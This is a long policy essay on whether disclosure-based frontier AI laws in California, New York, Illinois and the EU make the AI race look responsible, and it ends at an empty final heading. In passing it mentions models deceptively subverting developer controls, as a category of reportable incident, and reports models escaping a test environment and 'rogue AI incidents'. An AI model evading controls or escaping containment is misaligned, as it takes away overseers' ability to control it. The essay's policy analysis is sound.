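# The charge that incremental AI regulation legitimizes frontier racing

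## What incremental AI rules require and what they leave to developers

Incremental AI regulation requires the developers of the most powerful AI systems to publish safety plans, test their models and report serious incidents, but does not forbid, license or slow development. California, New York and Illinois have enacted such laws since 2025, and the European Union's AI Act is similar but stricter. Some critics argue that these laws do harm by making the competition to build ever stronger systems look responsible, which helps it continue. Defenders reply either that the laws impose real burdens on developers and give governments information they will need later, or that a race which never needed public approval cannot gain much from it. The strength of these arguments depends largely on what the laws require.

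### Frontier models and the race to build them

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Lawmakers single these models out because they could pose unusually serious risks, such as mass casualties or billion-dollar damage, according to Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026). Capability is hard to measure before a model exists, so the laws use the computing power used in training as a stand-in. California's SB 53 sets the threshold at more than 10²⁶ operations, or single arithmetic steps, counting later fine-tuning as well as the first training run (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). A chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second would need about 3,200 years to reach that threshold, and ten thousand such chips would need about four months.

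A handful of companies compete to build the next such model first, because customers, investors and skilled researchers favour whoever has the strongest model, and a lead tends to last only months. Governments also encourage this competition for political reasons. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine American, European and industry frameworks by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how the Trump administration turned federal policy toward winning a global AI race, above all against China. The critics call this competition frontier racing when developers pursue it at the expense of caution, for instance by testing for less time than they would if no rival were close behind.

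### Disclosure, evaluation and incident reporting

The central disclosure duty in all three states requires large developers to write and publish a safety framework, which describes how the company assesses and limits catastrophic risk from its models. SB 53 lists ten headings for the framework, including which capabilities the developer treats as dangerous, what safeguards it applies once a model has them, and how it protects the model from theft.

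Under SB 53's evaluation rules, a large developer must publish, by the day it releases a new model, summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results, and how much outside evaluators took part. The statute doesn't specify which tests the developer must run or what results the model must achieve.

For incident reporting, SB 53 gives a developer 15 days from discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority. Four kinds of event qualify:

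- unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers that training produces and that make up the model), or tampering with them or theft of them, if death or injury results;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass;
- loss of control of a model, if it causes death or injury;
- a model's use of deceptive techniques to subvert its developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

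Only the last of these can occur before anyone or anything has come to harm, so most near misses fall outside the duty.

Much of this depends on the definition of catastrophic risk, which the three states share. They define it as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also contribute in one of three ways: by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; by carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or by evading the control of its developer or user. A fall in a company's share price does not count as damage. The definition does not cover job losses, discrimination or political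 manipulation on any scale.

### The four regimes side by side

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026 (Goodwin 2025). New York and Illinois largely copied it. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it. The amended version, New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, became law in March 2026. It brought New York into line with California, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

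The EU's AI Act places some paperwork duties on providers of general-purpose models generally. It adds safety duties for models with "systemic risk", a status it presumes for models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. The law firm Crowell & Moring notes in *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* that this threshold is a tenth of the American figure. A voluntary Code of Practice details how providers can meet the duties.

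| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than 10²⁶ | More than 10²⁶ | More than 10²⁵ for safety duties, or designation by the European Commission |
| Revenue line for full duties | Over $500 million a year | Over $500 million | Over $500 million | None |
| What the developer publishes | Safety framework; report on each new model | Safety framework; report on each new model | The same, plus the report of a yearly independent audit | Summary of training data; the safety framework goes to the EU's AI Office, with a public summary where needed |
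| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days; 24 hours if life is at imminent risk | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is at imminent risk | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is at imminent risk | 2 to 15 days by severity, under the Code |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
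| Date of effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 | 2 August 2025; fines from 2 August 2026 |
| Text | AGORA | New York State Senate | Illinois General Assembly | AI Act as adopted in 2024, Articles 51 to 55 and 101 |

As of early December 2026, only the Californian and European rules are in force, so any claim about how the New York and Illinois laws affect developers is a forecast.

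A developer above the computing threshold but below $500 million in annual revenue does not have to publish a safety framework. It must still report incidents and publish a short notice about each model, covering such things as its release date, languages and intended uses. But the main penalty clause in each state applies only to large developers, so smaller ones cannot be fined under it for neglecting these duties. For the smallest company that California can fine, the state's $1 million maximum is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue. The European maximum for the same company would be €15 million.

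All three states require large developers to send the government summaries of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, by default every three months. These summaries and the incident reports are exempt from public-records requests, and developers may redact their published documents to protect trade secrets or security. All three states also forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. California and Illinois protect employees who report dangers, but the amended New York act does not.

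Illinois goes furthest of the three on verification. From 2028 a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year, give it access to unredacted material, and publish a summary of the findings with a redacted copy of the report. Neither party may have a financial stake in the other, and the auditor's payment may not depend on the result. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, says the audits confirm that companies comply "with their own standards". The statute does not require the auditor to judge whether those standards are good enough.

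### From SB 1047 to SB 53

California's legislature first passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. It was written by Scott Wiener, the state senator who later wrote SB 53, and covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million to train. It placed duties on suppliers of computing power as well as on developers, and it included what CSIS calls a kill switch, an obligation concerning the full shutdown of models that exceed certain risk thresholds. Carnegie Endowment (2025) counts liability for developers among the bill's most controversial provisions. Newsom vetoed the bill that September. According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), he objected that the bill imposed strict requirements on a model because of its size and paid too little attention to whether anyone was using it in a risky setting. He then convened a group of experts,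 whose June 2025 report recommended transparency, and SB 53 put that advice into law.

The bill narrowed further as it moved through the legislature. According to the official analysis, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), legislators dropped independent audits that would have begun in 2030, lowered the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. They also made internal-use risk assessments confidential and limited several categories of reportable incident to those that result in harm.

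New York went through much the same process. The Carnegie Endowment wrote at the time that RAISE, as the legislature first passed it, would have barred the release of models that posed certain risks. Amendments removed that bar and an audit requirement. CSIS generalizes from cases like these that the heaviest state proposals failed, while modest ones that mirror existing industry practice became law. This pattern is probably the most useful single fact for a critic of incremental rules, though we would also expect it if only modest rules had the votes to pass.

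California has since moved partway back toward the vetoed bill. In September 2026 Newsom signed two laws on accrediting and registering AI auditors. LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that later that month, amid alarm over rogue AI incidents, he ordered state agencies to develop new safety rules that revive parts of SB 1047. In November his office announced "next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight" in *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Mandatory standards could become restrictive if failing them kept a model off the market or halted its training.

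### What would make a rule restrictive

A rule is restrictive if it can stop, delay or cap development, either directly or by letting a government refuse permission. Examples would include a licence that a developer must obtain before training, a ceiling on computing power, a pause or a ban.

SB 53 clearly fails this test. Its only prohibitions bar developers from making false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or their handling of it, and from silencing or punishing employees who report dangers. Otherwise, it requires them only to write, publish, send or report something, or to follow their own frameworks. If a company finds that its new model can give expert-level help in making a biological weapon, SB 53 requires it to publish a summary of that assessment, with any redactions needed for security. The act does not prevent the company from releasing the model the same day,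 unless the company's own framework rules this out.

The exception in that last clause has some legal force because a large developer must comply with its own framework or face a fine. If a company has promised in its framework to halt training at some level of danger, California's attorney general can enforce that promise. But the company chose the promise and can rewrite it, provided it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection acknowledged that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards".

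New York and Illinois require large frontier developers to register, but not to have their models approved. Both statutes provide that no large developer may "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file and payment of its share of the administration costs. The statement covers the company's names, addresses, major owners and contact persons, and neither statute gives the agency grounds to refuse a complete filing because a model is dangerous. The fine for not having a statement on file is $1,000 a day plus the unpaid share. The law firm Akerman likens the Illinois act to federal securities law, which makes companies disclose and leaves buyers to judge. On its face, the act does not empower the state to decide which models are good or bad.

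One argument for leaving so much to developers is that AI changes too quickly for detailed prescriptive rules to keep up. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) makes this argument and concludes that lawmakers should begin with mandated transparency. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment study of how to implement SB 53, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) write that early rules may entrench bad policy, while late ones may leave society exposed. They say SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by generating evidence for later laws, and they call it "a critical first step" that should not be the last. The legislature's findings are more favorable to the industry. They open with California's world leadership in AI and the technology's promise for medicine and climate science, and they record that the major developers had already adopted safety frameworks voluntarily. A critic could fairly say that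 the statute turned a practice the companies had designed into the legal standard.

The European rules go further in three respects. They cover more kinds of harm, including large-scale manipulation and violations of rights. Article 55 of the AI Act also requires providers of systemic-risk models to evaluate them, including by adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), and to assess and mitigate the risks, regardless of what the providers have committed to in their own documents. Finally, providers must report serious incidents to the AI Office. OpenAI did so after its models escaped a test environment in July 2026, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*.

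Third, the European regime can lead to a model being held back or withdrawn. A company that signs the Code of Practice commits itself to proceed with developing, releasing or using a model only if it judges the systemic risks acceptable. The company makes that judgment by its own criteria, so the commitment resembles a Californian framework with a stopping rule built in. Article 93 of the Act is stronger because it allows the Commission to request that a provider restrict a model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it. No American state has given itself a comparable power in these laws. Even so, a provider needs no approval from the Commission before it trains a model or sells one, and a provider that withdrew a model from the European market would still be free to train a successor.

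## The argument in five premises, and who makes it

The American laws leave a developer free to train and release almost any model, provided it publishes the required documents and keeps to its own framework. Critics of incremental regulation start from that freedom. Spelled out in full, the charge against such rules has five premises:

1. Incremental rules leave the developer to decide whether to build a model and how fast.
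2. Lawmakers, courts, customers or the public take compliance as a sign that the developer is building responsibly.
3. Because they read compliance that way, they become less likely to stop or restrict the developer.
4. Developers therefore race more than they otherwise would.
5. The harm from the extra racing outweighs whatever the rules add in costs to developers and information for governments.

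Anyone who accepts all this should conclude that people who want the race slowed ought not to support such rules.

Suppose a developer publishes its framework, files its quarterly risk summaries on time, and then releases a model two weeks ahead of a rival after rushed testing. A legislator weighing a licensing bill learns that the company complies with the frontier safety law, concludes that the danger is under control, and votes no. The company no longer expects to need a licence, so it brings its next training run forward. If enough legislators, judges and customers reason the same way, and if the reports the state receives are of little use, the law has done more harm than good.

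### What each premise needs

Hardly anyone disputes that the developer keeps the decision. Lawfare, a legal-affairs site, published a piece defending SB 1047 and the RAISE Act partly because they let companies, not regulators, choose which of thousands of possible mitigations would do the least harm to innovation. So both sides read the clauses the same way but disagree about what follows from them.

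Whether compliance makes building look responsible is an empirical question about what people believe. Politicians have encouraged the belief. The California Governor's Office's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025) describes the law as "helping build public trust while also continuing to spur innovation". Representative Lori Trahan was more explicit in July 2026, when she and Jay Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill that would require risk frameworks, incident reports and independent audits. "Americans deserve confidence that the most powerful models are being developed responsibly," she said in the Office of Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026).

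But politicians also undercut the message. Suhas Subramanyam, another sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, used the same announcement to call the situation "a four-alarm fire" and the bill "only the first step". Newsom said SB 53 "does a little, not enough", a remark that the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) quotes against the law. All of this is evidence of what politicians want people to think. To show that people do think it, a critic would need something like polls, court rulings or purchasing rules that treat compliance as proof of care.

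The argument probably depends most on the claim that this perception makes restriction less likely. If a rule improves a developer's reputation but changes nobody's later vote or verdict, no harm follows. The claim is also hard to test, because that would require comparing the actual world with one in which the state passed no incremental rule.

New York is the most suggestive case. The RAISE Act lost its bar on dangerous releases, which had made the original bill restrictive, only after Newsom had signed SB 53. It also lost a requirement for safety standards that reasonably reduce the risk, according to a person familiar with the negotiations cited in Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025). SB 53 may have given Hochul a respectable lower standard to settle on. But Newsom vetoed SB 1047 when no state had a weaker law he could point to, so governors don't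 seem to need one to reject a strict bill.

The legislators who wrote these laws later acted in a way that counts against the charge. In 2026, after Illinois had passed its own act, legislators who wrote the California, New York and Illinois laws sent the AI companies a letter pressing for an agreement that third parties would verify. According to the California State Senate, they wanted the companies to act immediately rather than keep racing while governments catch up. Writing a modest law evidently did not persuade them that the industry was behaving responsibly. But these legislators are unusual, and the charge is mainly about those who pay less attention.

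Even if restriction does become less likely, racing increases only if the restriction would have passed and worked, or if developers are now holding back for fear of it. Neither condition is obviously met. A licence requirement in one state might send training elsewhere, and a company that already uses all the chips and researchers it can get can't go much faster.

Alex Bores, the assembly member who wrote the RAISE Act, argues in *The RAISE Act can stop the AI industry's race to the bottom* that regulation can reduce racing. He says a careful company is at a disadvantage in the market whenever its competitors skip safety steps and ship first. He thinks minimum standards remove this disadvantage, and he says New York has already solved the same problem in cybersecurity. If he is right, a rule could reduce racing even while making the industry look more respectable. His argument applies better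 to RAISE as the legislature first passed it than to the amended act, which mostly holds companies to standards they set themselves.

The last premise asks for a weighing, and a little notation makes clear what has to go into it. Let p₀ be the chance that an effective restriction passes if a state does not adopt the incremental rule, and p₁ the chance if it does. Let V be the benefit of the restriction and R the harm done if developers speed up in the meantime because they expect less interference. Let B be the good that the rule does in other ways, for instance by making developers spend more on testing. The charge then requires that

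(p₀ − p₁) × V + R > B.

Suppose R is zero and the rule lowers the chance of a restriction from 10% to 9%. The rule is then worth having only if B is more than a hundredth of V. People who fear human extinction, and who think only a halt would prevent it, will put V so far above B that even this small drop is enough for them to reject the rule. But a small rise would matter just as much to them. If a published test result or an incident report alarms legislators and lifts the chance to 11%, the charge fails unless developers speed up a great deal in the meantime. These people's judgment of the rule therefore depends almost entirely on whether p₁ is higher or lower than p₀, and the information the rule produces could raise p₁.

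If only the first three premises hold, they support the weaker conclusion that incremental rules make restrictive rules less likely. This gives campaigners a reason to resist clauses that block stricter laws, to say publicly that a compliant developer may still be building something dangerous, and to keep a stronger bill under consideration. That isn't enough reason to oppose the modest bill, since its benefits might still outweigh its political drawback.

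A critic could also think that a law does little damage itself and that safety groups' endorsements of it do more. The California Senate passed an earlier version of SB 53 by 37 votes to 0, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). When a bill has that kind of majority, one more endorsement barely changes its chances, so the harm the law itself does is mostly irrelevant to a safety group's decision to endorse it. But the group does control whether its own name helps to make compliance look like safety.

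### Four other complaints about weak rules

People often run the charge together with four other complaints. Each could be true while the charge is false.

The most common criticism is that the rules are too weak, but this is separate from the charge that they confer legitimacy, and a critic has to argue for each. ARI calls SB 53 "a good first step for transparency" but "woefully inadequate as a federal framework", because it lacks verification, minimum standards, a way to update its terms and any emergency power. As ARI reads the law, a large company could in effect announce that it does essentially nothing about catastrophic risk because it considers the risk unimportant. That announcement would publicly embarrass the company, so in this case a very weak rule would make the company look less responsible. Strict rules can also confer legitimacy, as passengers' trust in certified aircraft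 suggests.

A different complaint is that weak rules take up campaigners' time. Michael Dickens, who wants superintelligence banned, lists this first among their drawbacks in his essay *How valuable are weak AI safety regulations?* He thinks advocates should generally put additional time into strong regulation, because weak rules are unlikely to prevent extinction and there may not be much time. Campaigning for a weak rule would take up time even if the public never heard of it. It takes almost none when support requires only a short statement, and Dickens points out that SB 53 and RAISE weren't competing with any stronger bill.

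Others worry that passing modest laws makes people less willing to pass more. Dickens calls this regulation fatigue and imagines people asking, "we already have these rules in place, why do we need more?" Like legitimization, fatigue makes a restriction less likely, but the psychology is different. A tired legislator may think AI companies are reckless and still refuse to spend another session on them. Fatigue should also pass with time or after a frightening accident, while an accident might do less to sway a court that had come to accept compliance as proof of reasonable care. Fatigue and legitimization will often occur together, and it will rarely be clear which one caused a vote against a licensing bill.

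The remaining complaint is that industry captured the rules, meaning that companies shaped them to serve their own interests. Captured rules aren't necessarily lenient, since large companies might use a harsh rule to burden smaller rivals. A rule might also make racing look respectable without capture, if an independent regulator wrote it and didn't intend that effect. The evidence that industry captured SB 53 is mixed. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection acknowledged that legislators had narrowed the bill to meet opponents' concerns, and Anthropic supported the bill. Yet every registered opponent was a business group, and the California Chamber of Commerce and its allies still objected to a $1 million fine for what they called a possible paperwork error.

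The charge is distinct because it could apply to a rule with none of these faults. Even a well-drafted reporting law that used none of campaigners' resources and that no company had influenced could do harm if people mistook reporting for safety.

### The critics closest to the charge

The full argument is a reconstruction, and published critics tend to make only part of it. Among those who use the language of legitimation, Brennan, Kak and Myers West (2025) come closest to the full argument in their Tech Policy Press essay, *The Storm Clouds Looming Past the State Moratorium*. All three work at the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies. They wrote while Congress was considering a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, shortly after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had publicly called for regulation.

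They fear "weak regulation that serves to legitimize the AI industry's behavior" and lets business continue as usual. They cite facial recognition as a precedent. As calls to ban its use by police grew in 2019, several technology companies stopped resisting regulation and began to claim they supported it. Washington State then passed a law with Microsoft's backing that, as Brennan and colleagues describe it, prescribed optional audits and consultation instead of the ban many advocates had wanted.

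This covers much of the first three premises, but Brennan and colleagues don't make the full charge. They worry about a federal law that requires basic disclosures and forbids states to require more. Such a law, which is said to preempt state law, would stop the states even if it did nothing for the industry's reputation. Their main concerns are privacy, market dominance and the use of AI in schools, jobs and hospitals, and they don't argue that disclosure rules make developers race faster. They also call disclosures "necessary, and urgent". Finally, the essay's subtitle calls weak regulation "as bad as none", a weaker claim than the charge, which implies that a weak rule can be worse than none.

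In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (2026), the journalist Shakeel Hashim makes a related case against a draft federal bill that Anthropic had circulated to lawmakers. He warns that the bill could "slam" shut an open policy window and forestall stronger regulation. Most of his evidence concerns the draft's legal effects. It would displace the state frontier acts, let evaluators certify themselves, and give the Commerce Department no power to set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. To block a dangerous model, the department would have to persuade a federal court, which would decide every question without deferring to it. After the criticism, Anthropic said it would revise the preemption wording.

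PauseAI, a volunteer movement that wants an international pause, makes the simpler complaint that proposed regulation is too weak. Its *FAQ*, which seems to date from the time of GPT-4, applauds OpenAI and Google for calling for international regulation but says that current proposals "are not enough to prevent an AI catastrophe". The *FAQ* attributes the race to the bottom to market dynamics. It doesn't say that regulation makes these dynamics worse, which a supporter of the charge would have to add.

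Stop AI, ControlAI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) also want the development of superintelligence halted or banned. These groups and PauseAI are all absent from the committee's list of supporters and opponents of SB 53. Their absence is poor evidence of hostility to the bill and doesn't justify attributing the charge to any of them, because a group that wants a worldwide halt may not spend its time on a Californian reporting bill.

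### How advocates of stronger action treated the modest bills

Several groups that want much stronger action backed SB 53 anyway. The committee's list of supporters includes the Existential Risk Observatory, the Center for AI Policy, and the Future of Life Institute, which organized the 2023 open letter asking for a six-month pause on the largest AI training runs. After Newsom signed the bill, Kleinman (2025) applauded him on the institute's behalf in *Michael Kleinman reacts to breakthrough AI safety legislation*, calling the law "a landmark moment" but adding that more work remained.

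Encode, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action sponsored SB 53, so in practice they reject the charge's conclusion. In a press release from Encode, Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action argued that California should act because national leaders were failing to. She was comparing SB 53 with no law. The charge looks much stronger if the real alternative is a strict law a few years later, and this difference in baseline may explain a good part of the disagreement.

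Critics could nonetheless cite some of the supporters' own language. Economic Security California Action's *Victory! Governor Signs SB 53, Demonstrating Government Action to Make AI Safe* (2025) credits the government with making AI safe through a law that leaves the safety decisions to developers. Kleinman compares the new protections to those for pharmaceuticals, aircraft and sandwich shops, although the American government can keep a drug or an aircraft off the market and SB 53 gives California no such power over a model. Still, supporting the law doesn't seem to have softened the institute's view of the race. In November 2026 it publicized a statement by leading figures condemning Anthropic for a "reckless race" to recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that can build its own successors.

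Dickens gives the most systematic account of why someone who wants a ban might welcome weak rules. He lists four benefits:

- They reduce the risk slightly in a direct way. Mandatory tests, for example, have a small chance of catching a catastrophic problem in time.
- They build things that a later ban would need, such as a way for regulators to monitor who can develop advanced AI.
- They make warning shots more visible, because published tests and protected whistleblowers bring alarming behaviour to light.
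- They may make politicians more willing to consider strong rules.

He is doubtful about the last of these. The best evidence he found is a 1983 meta-analysis of the foot-in-the-door effect, the idea that people who grant a small request become more likely to grant a larger one. Its results were mixed and sometimes showed the opposite effect. He could also think of historical cases in which strong rules followed weak ones and others in which they didn't. Even a clear pattern would not show that the weak rules caused the strong ones.

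He weighs these against the lost time, the fatigue, slower technological progress, and the possibility that rules get in the way of more sensible self-regulation by companies. He finds the last hard to believe, given the companies' records. In a footnote he adds that a group demanding a global halt may confuse people if it also endorses transparency rules, though he expects to lose only a few of them this way.

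His verdicts on particular policies vary. He thinks export controls on AI chips and whistleblower protection are beneficial with almost no downside, though the effect of whistleblower protection would be small. He thinks people overrate capability tests but still ranks them among the better light-touch options. Incident reporting seems less promising to him because it only helps if an incident happens and someone notices it before it is too late. Mandatory safety frameworks are a minor gain that could backfire if companies write weak ones to avoid binding themselves. Overall, he calls weak regulations good and strong ones much better. He does not list legitimation among the downsides. This doesn't refute the charge, but because he also wants a ban and looked for the harms of weak rules, the omission suggests that the worry is far from universal among people who want one.

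The advocates' support for RAISE depended on the version. ARI praised the mandatory safeguards and the bar on dangerous releases in the bill that the legislature first passed. By the time Hochul had to decide, supporters knew that those provisions might not last. *Consider calling the NY governor about the RAISE Act*, posted on the rationalist forum LessWrong that December, warned that the act might be substantially modified before it became law.

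The groups became much more hostile when modest rules came with preemption. Obernolte and Trahan's first federal draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of June 2026, combined safety frameworks and penalties of up to $1 million a day with a three-year block on state laws about AI development. In MacKenzie's *Reps Trahan, Obernolte Propose Bill to Preempt State AI Laws*, ARI's president, Brad Carson, objects that the draft turns the existing floor on state legislation "into a federal ceiling". His group also ran advertisements in Massachusetts, Trahan's home state, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control but also opposed the preemption. The AI Now Institute's *Reject Federal Sandbox and Civil Immunity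 Bills* makes the same objection to two 2025 Senate bills, Ted Cruz's SANDBOX Act and Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act.

Encode's conduct shows the change most clearly. It sponsored SB 53, yet Hashim reports that its policy expert Nathan Calvin said Anthropic's draft made him "viscerally angry". Calvin argued that a court order restricting the development of frontier models would probably be harder to get under the draft than under existing law. His argument is close to the charge's claim that weak rules make restriction less likely, but he attributes the effect to the legal text and applies the argument to one bill. Encode can consistently back a reporting law that leaves stricter laws possible and fight one that rules them out.

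Congress now also has a restrictive proposal. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a bill to ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. Developers would then have to submit plans before building and get approval before public release, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Three state reporting laws did not stop politicians from proposing a ban, though getting one through Congress is much harder. At least at the federal level, the bill also weakens Dickens's point that modest bills have no stronger rival. Steinhauser credited Sanders and Casar with taking superintelligence seriously but did not endorse their ban, saying "a more measured approach is necessary".

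## When regulating an activity makes it look approved

The charge's second premise is that people take compliance with an incremental rule as a sign that a developer is building responsibly. Regulation doesn't always have this effect. Payday lenders hold state licences in much of the United States, but few people take the licence as a sign that payday loans are a good idea. An inspection certificate in a lift probably does reassure people, and it should. So anyone making the charge needs to explain which rules make an activity look approved, and what people come to believe about the activity as a result.

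### What kind of legitimacy a disclosure law could confer

*Managing Legitimacy* (Suchman, 1995) defines legitimacy as a general perception or assumption that an entity's actions are "desirable, proper, or appropriate" within some socially constructed system of norms and beliefs. Many later researchers have borrowed this definition. Legitimacy depends on what an audience thinks, so a reckless company can have legitimacy that a careful one lacks. Suchman distinguishes pragmatic, moral and cognitive legitimacy.

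Pragmatic legitimacy rests on the audience's self-interest. A bank that buys access to a model may prefer a supplier that complies with SB 53 because it then has less legal risk to worry about, whatever its managers think of the race. Moral legitimacy rests on a judgment that the activity is right. A disclosure law can support that judgment only indirectly, by letting a company say it followed the steps a legislature set. An activity has cognitive legitimacy when people find it easy to understand and take it for granted. Once an industry has filing deadlines, a registration fee and a form for reporting accidents, it starts to resemble trucking or insurance, and people may stop considering that the state could forbid it.

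The premise is about moral legitimacy, but critics might have a stronger argument if they focused on cognitive legitimacy. They would not need to show that anyone believes developers are careful, because even a legislator who thinks the companies are reckless could come to treat the race as a permanent part of the economy that the state can only manage. This change in attitude would be hard to detect, since pollsters usually ask whether people trust or approve of something and rarely whether they can imagine its absence. It would also be hard to attribute to SB 53. Millions of people were using chatbots before the law took effect, and that probably did far more than a reporting deadline to make AI development seem normal.

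### Permitting, registering, certifying and endorsing

A government that regulates something may be doing any of four things, and they justify very different amounts of confidence.

| What the authority does | What the public can infer | Everyday example | Closest match in frontier AI law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permits | The activity is lawful | A fishing permit | New York and Illinois let a large developer operate once it has filed a disclosure statement and paid its share of costs |
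| Registers | The authority knows who is doing it | A number plate | The disclosure statement itself |
| Certifies | Someone has checked it against a standard | A restaurant's hygiene grade | Illinois's audits from 2028, which check developers against their own frameworks |
| Endorses | The authority recommends it | A public vaccination campaign | None in the duties, though politicians have praised the industry |

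Real cases often combine these. A driving licence permits its holder to drive and also certifies skill, because an examiner has watched the holder drive. A number plate only connects a car to an owner, but where cars must pass an inspection to get plates, people can reasonably infer from the plate that the car is fairly safe. What people should infer therefore depends on what the authority checks, which most people don't know in much detail.

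Food labeling is a closer comparison. A published AI safety framework is mostly like a list of ingredients, because the developer writes it and officials don't grade it. The state can require a manufacturer to list ingredients accurately without taking any view on whether people should eat the product. A hygiene grade is different because it records an inspector's judgment of a kitchen.

A framework deserves less confidence than an ingredient list in one respect, because the ingredients are already in the packet, while much of a framework describes what the company plans to do. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* criticizes SB 53 for providing "disclosure of intentions" where good governance would need demonstrated capabilities and verified compliance. A framework deserves more confidence in another respect, because California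 can fine a large developer for breaking its own promises. The bigger problem is probably that a framework looks like a certificate. It contains risk thresholds, test procedures and safeguards, and the state requires it, so a reader who knows only this could easily suppose that an official had read it and found it good enough.

Illinois's audits will come closer to real certification. They resemble a restaurant paying an independent inspector to confirm that its staff follow hygiene rules the restaurant wrote itself. The certificate would be worth something, but customers would have to read the rules to know how much. Audits will probably reassure people more than disclosure alone does, and they should, because a rule with better verification deserves more trust. This is awkward for critics who complain both that SB 53 lacks verification and that it makes developers look responsible. The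 certification effect is a problem only when it raises people's confidence by more than the rule justifies.

### How visible structures become proof of compliance

The best-developed theory of how this happens comes from the sociologist Lauren Edelman, who studied American laws against discrimination at work. In Edelman, Krieger and colleagues' *When organizations rule*, published in 2011, the process runs roughly as follows:

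1. A legislature passes a vague law. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibited employers from discriminating but said little about what they had to do to comply.
2. Employers who are unsure what will satisfy the law build visible structures, such as grievance procedures and anti-harassment policies. Lawyers and personnel managers spread these from firm to firm.
3. People inside the firms come to treat the structures as compliance, whether or not discrimination has fallen.
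4. Judges come to do the same. They infer from the existence of a grievance procedure that the employer treated people fairly.

By the end, the companies have largely determined what the law means in practice. Edelman calls this legal endogeneity, because the content of the law comes from within the organizations it regulates. She and her colleagues examined a random sample of 1,024 federal court opinions from 1965 to 1999 and found that judges increasingly deferred to such structures over the period.

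Symbolic compliance is most likely when a law is ambiguous, its results are hard to measure, and professionals interpret it for the companies. Frontier AI rules fit this description fairly well. SB 53 specifies which headings a framework must have but not how safe a model must be. Catastrophes are rare, so a regulator can't judge a framework by counting failures, as it might with factory accidents. California and Illinois have also legislated for a profession of AI auditors.

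Edelman's account fits AI imperfectly, though. Grievance procedures spread widely among employers after the civil rights laws passed, whereas AI developers' safety frameworks came before SB 53, which then made them compulsory. Californian judges don't need decades to accept a framework as compliance, because writing and following one is already most of what the act requires of a large developer. SB 53 also contains no broader duty to avoid catastrophic risk, so a hollow framework can't help a developer escape such a duty under that act, whereas in Edelman's cases hollow structures helped employers escape a real prohibition.

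The danger is greater in other lawsuits, such as negligence cases, where a judge might take a well-kept framework as evidence of reasonable care. Legislatures can also write that inference into a statute as a safe harbour. Edelman's evidence suggests that judges could draw it without such a provision, but the process she studied took decades, and SB 53 has been in force for less than a year.

Structures that companies build for show may also work. *Political Economy and Working Law* (2019), an essay on Edelman's later book, argues that managers don't always do harm when they reinterpret legal duties in their own terms. *Structure, Agency, and Working Law* (2019) leaves open when symbolic structures might be effective. For example, a company may hire a safety team mainly to satisfy a statute and then find that the team takes its job seriously.

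### Laws that try to inform without approving

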